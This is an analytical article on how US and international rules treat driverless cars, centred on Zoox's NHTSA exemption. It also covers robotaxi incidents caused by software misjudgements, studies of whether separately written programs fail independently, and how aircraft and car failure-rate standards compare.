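US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can challenge the certification afterwards. A fully self-driving car does not need the agency's approval if it has the required human controls (Shepardson, 2026). A company may therefore have a good reason to keep the steering wheel even if nobody will use it.

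In June 2022, Zoox first tried to certify its car without an exemption from federal safety standards. In a letter defending that decision, Zoox (2022) argued that federal standards should set a level of performance and let the manufacturer choose the equipment. On that view, a car that stops within the required distance can meet the brake standard without a pedal. Zoox had tested the car against 20 standards using NHTSA's procedures as written, and against four more with minor changes. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls.

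NHTSA interpreted the standards as requiring hand and foot controls, mirrors and wipers even in a car that nobody would drive. Zoox still maintained that it had certified the car in good faith, but in its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) it asked for permission to run a demonstration service. NHTSA agreed on the condition that Zoox not charge for rides.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption in August 2025. General Motors had filed two such petitions and withdrawn both, the second in October 2024. NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox an exemption that runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox's demonstration fleet had 105 vehicles at the time, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

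The exemption covers parts of eight federal standards:

| Standard | Subject | Likely reason the car does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| 103 and 104 | Defrosting, wiping and washing the windscreen | No driver needs to see through it |
| 108 | Lamps | No hand control for the turn signals, and lamps that change colour |
| 111 | Rear visibility | No mirrors |
| 135 | Brakes | No brake pedal |
| 201 and 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | No sun visors, and different airbag labels |
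| 205 | Window glass | Rules about a driver's view |

NHTSA probably did not relax its crash tests for Zoox, though the entry for standards 201 and 208 could give that impression. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA describes its planned changes to the same two standards as concerning sun visors and warning labels. Zoox's application also included a separate document on its airbag label.

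### The agency's reasoning and conditions

NHTSA granted the exemption on the grounds that the car is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. For the brakes, this means comparing its stopping distances with those of a car that has a brake pedal. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Roy, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, 2026).

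That comparison leaves out the driver's ability, in an ordinary car, to press the brake pedal when the software has failed to notice a hazard. A Zoox may stop in a shorter distance once its computer commands the brakes, but the stopping test does not measure whether the computer will do so in time. NHTSA acknowledged in its ruling that it has no performance requirements for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and that it has no authority to demand a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption.

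NHTSA tried to cover some of this gap with conditions. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and it cannot sell the cars to the public. The agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures. Requiring reports of inappropriate stops is sensible because the car usually responds to a serious fault by stopping.

### Objections from unions and safety groups

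The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to reject the application. Its *Zoox Petition for Exemption TTD Comments* (2026) argued that passengers might be unable to get out after a crash or system failure. Manual driving controls would not open a jammed door, so this is an objection to the doors. Zoox's backup 12-volt batteries can open them if both main batteries fail, and rescuers can follow entry instructions printed on the airbags. But a bad crash could also cut the 12-volt supply, and passengers would then need a manual release.

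Duplicate computers protect much better against a broken part than against the hacking the federation warned about. If both motion computers accept commands from the same source or have the same security flaw, an intruder may be able to control both.

The unions also objected that Zoox had given too little detail about where and in what conditions its cars could drive safely. They wanted NHTSA to approve any change to those limits in advance. The Operational Authorizations may partly meet this request, depending on how specific they are. The ban on public sales partly meets the federation's demand that Zoox keep control of its vehicles at all times. But the federation had asked for much broader reporting, including every malfunction, every remote intervention and every time a car resorted to a minimal risk condition. Those reports would show how often the backups had to work, which crash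 reports alone do not.

Its last objection was that NHTSA should write enforceable rules for all driverless vehicles instead of exempting one company at a time. NHTSA is now proposing changes to several standards and expects they may make individual exemptions unnecessary. But most of those changes would remove equipment requirements. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop performance standards for automated driving, so thousands of cars could be in service before such standards exist.

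Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. That goes too far, given the mileage Waymo has published, but other companies' mileage is weak evidence of the safety of Zoox's car.

Supporters of the application made a narrower argument. The R Street Institute, a think tank, noted that regulators wrote the federal standards assuming a human would be in control. MEMA (2026), an association of vehicle suppliers, pointed to its earlier comments on technology-neutral rules and removing unnecessary regulatory barriers. The lack of a driver is a good reason to drop the wipers, but it does not show that the computer drives well enough.

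### The brake pedal proposal

On 25 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars that only an automated driving system (ADS) can drive, as Popa reported in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the proposal, any manufacturer could leave out the pedal in these cars without needing an exemption or facing a limit on numbers. Cars that keep manual controls would still need a pedal.

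The required stopping distances would stay the same, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. A car with fully working brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. NHTSA would use different test procedures because the car's own systems, rather than a test driver, would have to apply the brakes.

The more important tests for redundancy are those in which part of the system has failed. The current standard allows a car 168 metres to stop from 100 km/h after it loses one hydraulic circuit or the power assistance. Allowing ten metres for the brakes to take hold, the car must slow at about 2.4 m/s², compared with 6.4 m/s² with fully working brakes. The parking brake in the earlier example, which slowed a car at 2 m/s², needed 193 metres and would fail this test. A driverless car that has lost its main brake unit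 therefore needs a better backup than that parking brake to match the standard for ordinary cars.

According to NHTSA's summary, the proposal keeps the stopping distance requirements for all cars. This suggests that the limits after a partial failure would remain, though the summary does not mention them separately. The test for lost power assistance would need a new design, because it currently measures whether a driver can stop the car by pressing harder. An equivalent test for a Zoox might switch off one brake control unit, then the other, then each power supply, and measure the stopping distance each time. This would check the backups much better than a single stop with everything working.

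The proposal would also revise the rules on brake warning lights, because a warning in a driverless car has to reach the ADS or the company that runs the fleet.

The proposal was not yet final when NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption on 30 July.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals, but in early August Axios reported that the company had not sought an exemption for it. An exemption like Zoox's covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year, which would be a serious limit for a company that wants to build robotaxis in large numbers. Tesla has instead relied on self-certification, expecting the government to remove the rules that block the car.

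Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise, Aurora and Lyft, thinks the Zoox ruling helps Tesla. NHTSA has now put on record that the performance of the driving system is not central to whether a vehicle meets the standards. This makes it harder to challenge Tesla's certification on the grounds that its cars rely only on cameras.

Grant's argument does not address the missing pedal. Zoox certified a car without one in 2022, and NHTSA disagreed with Zoox's reading of the rules. Unless the Cybercab differs in a relevant way, Tesla has the same problem until the new brake rule takes effect or NHTSA changes its interpretation. The agency could choose not to act against the car in the meantime.

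None of this depends on how good the Cybercab's backups are. A car with three independent brake systems would break the equipment rule if it had no pedal, even though a car with a pedal and only one brake controller could meet it.

### Which equipment a backup can replace

The claim that redundancy makes a car lighter is partly right, but it treats several kinds of equipment as if they were alike:

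| Older equipment | Its purpose | Can backup channels replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls, such as the steering wheel and pedals | Let a person drive | Yes, if the ADS can bring the car to safety after a fault |
| Mechanical links, such as the steering column | Let a person steer or brake when the power fails | Yes, with a second powered channel |
| Crash structure, seat belts and airbags | Protect people in a collision | No, while something can still hit the car |

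Manual controls and mechanical links are useful only if someone is ready to operate them. Removing the steering column from a driverless car therefore does not make it less safe, provided that the powered steering has an adequate backup.

Boeing had more to gain from removing mechanical controls than Zoox did. Fly-by-wire replaced cables tens of metres long and allowed smaller control surfaces, whereas a car's steering column is only about a metre long, and removing it does not allow smaller wheels or brakes. Even so, Boeing kept cables to the 777's stabilizer and two of its spoilers as a last resort.

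### The weight of a Zoox

Zoox gives its car a gross weight rating of 3,000 kg, the most it may weigh when loaded. Its empty weight is probably about 2,650 kg, which would leave roughly 350 kg for four people and their bags. That is heavy for a four-seater. A Tesla Model Y, which seats five and has full manual controls, weighs about 2,000 kg.

Zoox's safety report does not give the masses of the parts the company left out or added, so only a rough estimate is possible. If a steering wheel, column, pedals, wipers and mirrors weigh 50 kg together, which is probably an overestimate, leaving them out would make a car of this size less than 2% lighter. A battery pack weighs very roughly 6 kg per kilowatt-hour, so about 8 kilowatt-hours of extra battery would add back all of that weight. The second set of steering gear would add back some of it too.

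The battery probably accounts for much more of the car's weight than its duplicate systems do. Zoox called the battery "larger than virtually any other on the market" in 2021, and designed it to run the car all day on one charge. A robotaxi with a single battery would need about as much capacity to work the same hours.

Splitting that capacity between two packs adds casing, switches and wiring, but it does not double the weight. In normal use the packs work in parallel, like a single battery. If one fails, the car loses about half its remaining range. Dividing a part the car already needs, instead of carrying a full-size spare, can keep redundancy fairly light. This works less well for steering racks, because the car needs a full rack at each end to steer well.

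### Why the crash structure stays

Better backups reduce the chance that a car causes a crash by losing its steering or brakes, but they do much less to prevent a crash with a drunk driver who runs a red light. A good ADS will avoid some of these collisions by braking or swerving, but a car waiting in a queue often has no room to move.

US roads had about 0.44 deaths per million vehicle hours in 2025. If a fifth of those killed (an invented share) were in a car that someone else hit through no fault of its own driver, they would account for about 88 deaths per billion vehicle hours, which even perfect steering and brakes would not prevent. Zoox's safety report cites evidence that belts roughly halve the risk of death for people in the front seats. If the same applied to everyone, removing the belts would add another 88 deaths per billion hours. That is far more than the number of deaths a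 company could prevent by reducing control failures from, for example, ten per billion hours to one.

Airliners don't need to be built to survive a mid-air collision because controllers keep them miles apart. Oncoming cars on an ordinary road pass within a metre or two of each other, often with only a painted line between them. If every vehicle on a road were automated and very rarely failed, designers might have a case for lighter crash structures. They would still have to consider fallen trees, software errors and animals.

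Removing the driver's equipment made Zoox's airbags more complicated, and the company did not try to save weight here. A conventional front airbag pushes against the steering wheel or dashboard behind it. Zoox's vehicle has neither, so the company developed a horseshoe-shaped curtain airbag to provide a firm surface for the frontal airbags, which drop from the ceiling. Other airbags protect passengers from the side and stop debris from coming in behind their heads.

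Because the seats face each other and the car drives in both directions, either pair of passengers may be travelling backwards. In a frontal crash, the backward-facing pair are pushed into their seats while the others are thrown against their belts. Any seat can face either way in a crash, so Zoox has to protect all four passengers equally well. The company assesses each seat against the requirements for a five-star US crash rating. The car will not set off until sensors and a camera confirm that everyone is wearing a belt properly, and it tightens the belts if the ADS detects an imminent collision.

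Weight also affects people outside the vehicle. If a Zoox weighing about 2,650 kg and a 1,500 kg car met head-on at 50 km/h each and stayed together after the impact, the Zoox's speed would change by about 36 km/h and the smaller car's by about 64 km/h, so the smaller car's occupants would suffer a much more violent impact. A lighter robotaxi would be safer for other road users, but its own passengers would lose some of the protection its mass gives them.

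Nuro could leave out more safety equipment because its R2X delivery vehicle carried only cargo. The R2X had no seats, passenger compartment or manual controls. Nuro argued that standards meant to protect occupants served no purpose in it, and NHTSA granted an exemption in 2020. Nuro's argument did not depend on the vehicle having more than one computer. The R2X still needed reliable steering and brakes to protect pedestrians and people in other cars.

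## Robotaxi incidents that duplicate hardware did not prevent

Reliable steering and brakes protect pedestrians only if the software uses them correctly. Several serious robotaxi incidents involved cars with no known broken part. In most of these incidents the software misjudged a situation, and in one a power cut affected hundreds of cars at once.

### Two cars that pulled over after a collision

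On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped in less than two seconds. It then began to pull over almost immediately, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no software fault and no sensor, actuator or computer failure that could have contributed to the incident. By "software fault" it presumably meant a malfunction, since Cruise's program ran normally but produced wrong results.

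The brakes worked, but the software applied them late. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. The software had trouble tracking her as she fell and did not command braking until about half a second after she landed. A human driver would probably have hit her too.

The more serious mistake came after the impact. Only her raised leg had been in the lidar's view, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the impact as a side collision. Classifying it as frontal would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop. A side camera showed her feet and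 lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as a person's.

A monitor for mechanical faults ended the dragging. The woman's body made the wheels turn at different speeds, which the monitor registered as a fault, and the car slowed to a stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor misidentified the problem, but slowing down was the right response to anything holding the wheels back.

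In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a car that has hit something should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

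Eight months later, a Waymo car also tried to pull over after a collision. Bauranov reports in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the car hit a metal barrier while turning, and the barrier hooked onto it. The car kept going, pushing the barrier and scraping five parked vehicles before it stopped. Bauranov does not mention any broken part, and the motors and steering presumably still worked, since the car could push the barrier down the street. He adds that federal records show other robotaxis continuing to move after they hit cyclists, pedestrians and pets. He wants regulators to make every company test for a hazard that one of them has found.

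### One mistake in every car

A mistake in the driving software affects every car that runs the same version, unlike a worn steering motor, which affects one car. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix. This happened five more times there on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

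According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its driving systems that could use freeways without a driver. It updated the software to recognise the zones better and to slow the car when it may be in one, but replaced no parts.

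Other Waymo recalls had similar causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

A second computer running the same software on the same sensor data would have repeated each of these mistakes. In the beta-factor model, beta is the share of failures that affect all the duplicate units at once, and for such mistakes it is close to 100%. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts design mistakes with physical wear, which generally makes parts fail independently.

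Sharing software across a fleet makes repairs quicker. Waymo began installing the construction-zone update on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had it by 29 June. But Waymo found the software's mistakes only after cars had entered construction zones.

### Whether separately written programs fail independently

One remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs, as Airbus did for the A320. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

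Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Once a program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a 28th program they had tested heavily.

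Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many cases as would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures.

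Some students had made the same mistake. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The researchers later found that quite different mistakes could also cause failures on the same inputs, because some inputs were harder to handle correctly. Driverless cars also encounter hard inputs, such as a person lying partly under the car, which is difficult for almost any recognition software, whoever wrote it.

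Critics, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, blamed Knight and Leveson's results on casual programming and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. Knight and Leveson had limited their own conclusion to the problem they tested, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

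In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors in place of students. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, compares the results of the two experiments:

| Programs | Shared failures expected if independent | Shared failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Students, in Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
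| AI agents, in Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, in Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, in Rust | 6 | 424 |

Using agents from several vendors did not make the failures independent, and neither did using different programming languages.

Separate programs still reduce failures. In their reply, Knight and Leveson report that groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program, an 18-fold improvement. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was 30-fold. But if the students' programs had been independent, groups of three would have failed on only about one case in a million. Multiplying the individual failure rates would therefore have made the system look about 40 times safer than it was.

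It is doubtful that an 18-fold improvement would justify the cost of a second full driving program. The figure comes from programs of a few hundred lines with one correct answer per case, whereas a driving program is far larger and usually has several acceptable answers.

### Simple rules as a backup

A cheaper option is an independent checker, such as Waymo's path checker. It only has to prevent certain dangerous actions, not drive the car, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the main software.

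Koopman's advice to wait for remote staff could become a rule that keeps the brakes on after any contact until an operator has looked at the camera images and released the car. This rule needs only three yes-or-no inputs: whether the car has hit something, whether it has a connection, and whether the operator has released it. Engineers can test all eight combinations of these inputs, but they cannot test every scene that a camera might record.

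The rule would have kept the Cruise car still, because the software had detected the collision and was wrong only about where the woman was. It would probably have stopped the Waymo car before it reached the parked vehicles, if the car had registered contact with the barrier.

A checker also needs information that does not come from the system it checks. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a checker could compare the car's route with a list of planned roadworks, which does not depend on the car's cameras or lidar. Waymo similarly improved how it identifies planned roadwork zones.

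Simple rules can also be wrong. A car that waits for an operator after every collision may wait on a level crossing or next to a fire, and may be there a long time if the operator doesn't answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a remote operator a request to confirm the way is clear. The car stays where it is until someone answers.

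The cars' hardware appears to have worked well. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo saw no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 pm the requests began arriving much faster than usual and response times grew. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

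People had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. Suppose each car had become stuck independently, on average once in 1,000 hours of operation (a hypothetical rate). Even if all 829 cars had operated from noon to 11 pm, only about nine would have needed retrieving, probably in different places at different times. A towing crew that can easily handle nine retrievals may not cope with 63.

All the cars shared the remote operators as a backup, so a moderate increase in requests can turn a short wait into a long one. As an invented example, suppose ten operators each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. At 500 requests an hour, the cars rarely wait long. At 900, the queue grows by 300 an hour, so a car that asks for help after the first hour waits 30 minutes.

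The same power cut also threatened the link between the cars and the operators. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be dangerous in an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo's facilities also lost power that afternoon, and duplicate processors in each car would not have prevented any of these problems.

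Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, because the cars followed a cautious rule that had worked in smaller power cuts, and Waymo did not have enough operators for a large one. But the rule also contributed to the problem by making cars request help with a task they could usually do alone. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also now send its cars information about which area has lost power, so that they request help less often.

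### When stopping causes harm

At least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services during the power cut, according to SFCTA. An ambulance was 40 minutes late, and stopped cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer. Some robotaxis also blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the operators treat each car separately.

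A car's exposure time ends when it stops, because it no longer needs its backup steering. But stopping does not end the risk to other people, and may create new risks. Koopman points out that the standard definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition doesn't account for an ambulance delayed by the stopped car.

Knight and Leveson give two older examples of what a system can do when its programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, the flap control system disconnected if a disagreement lasted too long, and the crew could still fly and land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. This is a good fail-safe because it also holds back the trains behind, a protection that a robotaxi lacks when it stops in a traffic lane.

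Cruise sorted faults into five "degraded states", each with its own response. Most of them have a rough equivalent in an airliner:

| Fault in a Cruise car | What the car was meant to do | Closest choice for an airline pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish its shift | Complete the flight and report the fault |
| Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip within stricter limits, then return to base | Continue to the destination within stricter limits |
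| Fault that could affect its ability to drive | Pull over at the side of the road | Divert to a suitable airport |
| Partial loss of the main driving system | Use the backup system to slow down and steer clear of junctions | Land at the nearest usable airport |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane | None, since a backup has to fly the aircraft to a runway |

A pilot cannot stop at once, which is the easiest option in the table. But pilots often have time to work through a checklist and pick an airport, as the JetBlue crew did when they diverted to Tampa. Air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of the way, and fire engines can wait beside the runway. A car may have only seconds to choose a place to stop, and nobody clears the road for it.

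All five of Cruise's degraded states begin with a system malfunction that the car has detected, so none covers a car whose parts all work but whose software has misunderstood the scene. The car in the October 2023 crash entered a degraded state only after it hit the woman, and only because her body was affecting the wheels.

Pilots can sometimes notice that a working system is doing the wrong thing by comparing the instruments with what they see out of the window. They also misjudge situations, as the crew of Air France 447 did, and airline crews with the same training may make similar mistakes. But two crews are much less alike than two cars running the same software, so other crews may keep control after the same failure, as they did in earlier cases of unreliable airspeed.

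## Who checks the redundancy: aircraft certification and vehicle rules

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, a regulator has to approve the design, including how it handles failures. A robotaxi company in the United States needs no such approval for its driving system or its backups. New United Nations rules are closer to the aviation model, but they require a manufacturer to argue that its car is safe rather than meet a fixed failure rate.

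### The aircraft rule

Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations, which covers most systems on large aircraft, uses the failure classes that Boeing applied to MCAS. The FAA defines the three most serious ones as follows, and its guidance attaches a number to each:

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
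| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The FAA began using numbers like these in 1982. The strictest one comes from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total among them:

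10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 was an assumption, so an aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures could barely meet the target for each one and still have three times the intended total risk.

The ban on catastrophic single failures applies however unlikely the failure is. A part that fails once in a trillion hours still breaks the rule if its failure alone would bring the aircraft down. The ban covers mechanical parts as well as electronics. A few hazards, such as a bursting engine rotor, have separate rules. Wheel brakes also have their own rule, under which a single failure may at most double the stopping distance. The US car standard similarly allows a longer stopping distance after a partial brake failure.

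### How manufacturers look for shared causes

Because the FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, two identical computers do not automatically count as two channels. The FAA's guidance refers manufacturers to ARP 4761, an industry guideline with three ways of checking:

- **By place:** Engineers go through the aircraft one compartment at a time, looking for equipment that a leak or fire could disable together.
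- **By event:** They take a bird strike, a burst tyre or a lightning strike and trace everything it could damage.
- **By calculation:** Wherever the safety analysis multiplies two probabilities, they check whether the two parts share software, a supplier or a maintenance procedure.

These checks find only the causes someone thinks to look for. They would probably have missed the fuel ice that affected the 777 at Heathrow.

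*System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) amended the rule to treat hidden, or latent, failures more strictly. Until then, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft on which one hidden failure and one more failure could together be catastrophic. A manufacturer that keeps such a combination must now show that another layer of protection is impractical. The probability of the hidden failure must be no more than one in 1,000, and once it has happened, the probability of the second failure must be no more than one in 100,000 per flight hour.

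The car in the earlier example, with two channels that each failed once in 10,000 hours and a backup checked every 1,000 hours, would fail both numerical tests. The chance that its backup had already failed at any given moment was about 5%, 50 times the limit. Checking the backup every 20 hours would reduce that chance to an average of one in 1,000, which is the limit, but the main channel would still fail ten times as often as the rule allows. The amended rule also makes the necessary inspections mandatory for airlines. European regulators had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

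The FAA classes a design mistake, such as a programming mistake, as an error rather than a failure, and does not expect the manufacturer to calculate its probability. Instead, the manufacturer has to follow a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse.

FAA engineers, or people the agency authorises to act for it, check the evidence before the aircraft enters service. The reliability of this approval depends on classifying hazards correctly, as the "major" rating for MCAS showed. In 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress directed the FAA by law to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

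### Leaving with a failed backup

Airliners may take off with some of their backups out of order. The regulator approves a master minimum equipment list for each aircraft type, and each airline adapts it into its own list, which may be stricter but not looser. The list specifies which equipment may be out of order at departure, any conditions that then apply (such as avoiding icing), and a repair deadline. The 777's time limits for flying with failed processor lanes or a failed computer work this way.

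The deadline matters because flights with a failed backup can account for most of the total risk. Suppose that an aircraft has three independent channels, any one of them sufficient, and that each fails once in 10,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, the rate at which all three fail is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If one is already out of order at departure, the rate is 10⁻⁷. An aircraft that spends 1% of its flying time in that state has an average rate of:

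0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

That 1% of the flying time carries about 90% of the risk.

The British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed a similar list for automated vehicles. The list would name the subsystems that must be free of faults before the vehicle can drive in a given mode, and a vehicle could have several lists for different conditions. For example, a car with a failed radar might be allowed to drive in clear weather but not in fog. US federal rules contain no such list for robotaxis, so each operator sets its own policy, as Cruise did with its five degraded states.

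### The car industry's standard

Most carmakers use ISO 26262, which is an industry standard, not a US law. Its strictest grade, level D, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. The target for levels B and C is fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour, and level A has no numerical target.

ISO 26262 limits single points of failure but does not forbid them. At level D, faults that can cause the hazard on their own and that no safety mechanism catches should account for no more than 1% of the failure rate of the hardware involved, and hidden faults for no more than 10% of the remainder. The standard covers only electrical and electronic systems, which excludes mechanical parts such as the steering rack. In an airliner, a comparable part would have to meet the ban on catastrophic single failures.

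The standard also allows a carmaker to split one demanding requirement across two independent parts. If preventing a wrong steering command is a level D requirement, the carmaker could develop one steering computer to level D, or it could develop a main computer and a separate monitor to level B each, which requires less rigorous testing and documentation. Aviation guidelines allow a similar split.

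A carmaker that splits a requirement this way has to show that no shared cause will make both parts fail. Anything the parts share, such as a power supply, generally still has to meet level D. The split makes development easier, but the same 10⁻⁸ hardware failure target still applies to the two parts together.

Carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that ISO 26262 does not cover because they arise when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that a system that relies on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously without any of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Cruise's pull-over after the collision in San Francisco was probably a hazard of this kind.

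### What the two figures count

It is tempting to conclude that airliners are ten times safer than cars because one target is 10⁻⁹ and the other 10⁻⁸. But they count different things:

| | Aircraft target | Car target |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 10⁻⁸ per operating hour |
| Applies to | Each possible catastrophic failure | Each level D safety goal, such as keeping control of the steering |
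| Event counted | A failure expected to kill two or more people | A failure to meet the goal, whether or not it hurts anyone |
| Equipment counted | Mechanical, hydraulic and electronic | Electrical and electronic only |
| Design mistakes | Not in the figure | Not in the figure |

As a hypothetical example, if one in ten steering failures killed somebody, a car that just met its target would have one fatal steering failure per billion hours, the same figure as the aircraft target. But an airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, and the car's figure excludes failures such as a jammed steering rack.

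The difference in hours of use affects the number of failures more than the tenfold gap between the targets does. The world's airliners fly very roughly 80 million hours a year, so a type of failure that just met the aircraft target would happen about once in 12 years. Americans drive about 80 billion vehicle hours a year. If every vehicle just met the level D target, American vehicles would violate each safety goal about 800 times a year.

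The car target looks adequate for today's small robotaxi fleets but may be too loose for those of the 2030s. Waymo's 4,000 cars would drive about 17.5 million hours a year if each worked 12 hours a day. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, the fleet would fail to meet a given safety goal about once in six years. The International Energy Agency forecasts 700,000 to three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Working the same hours, they would have about 30 to 130 such failures a year.

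### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. It voted twice because two international agreements cover different groups of countries. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. A matching global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, Canada and China, do not have to accept each other's approvals. The forum's officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027, CTV News reports.

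An ADS has to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It also needs a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm notes that the regulation sets no single performance figure. Both regulations rely more on these documents and on monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, according to a session report on the GlobalAutoRegs page *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

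For its first Level 3 system, which drives itself but can ask the driver to take over, BMW drew its safety evidence from engineering risk analysis, statistical methods and planned experiments, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*. The evidence covered faults, performance limits and gaps in the specification. Regulators then approved the system.

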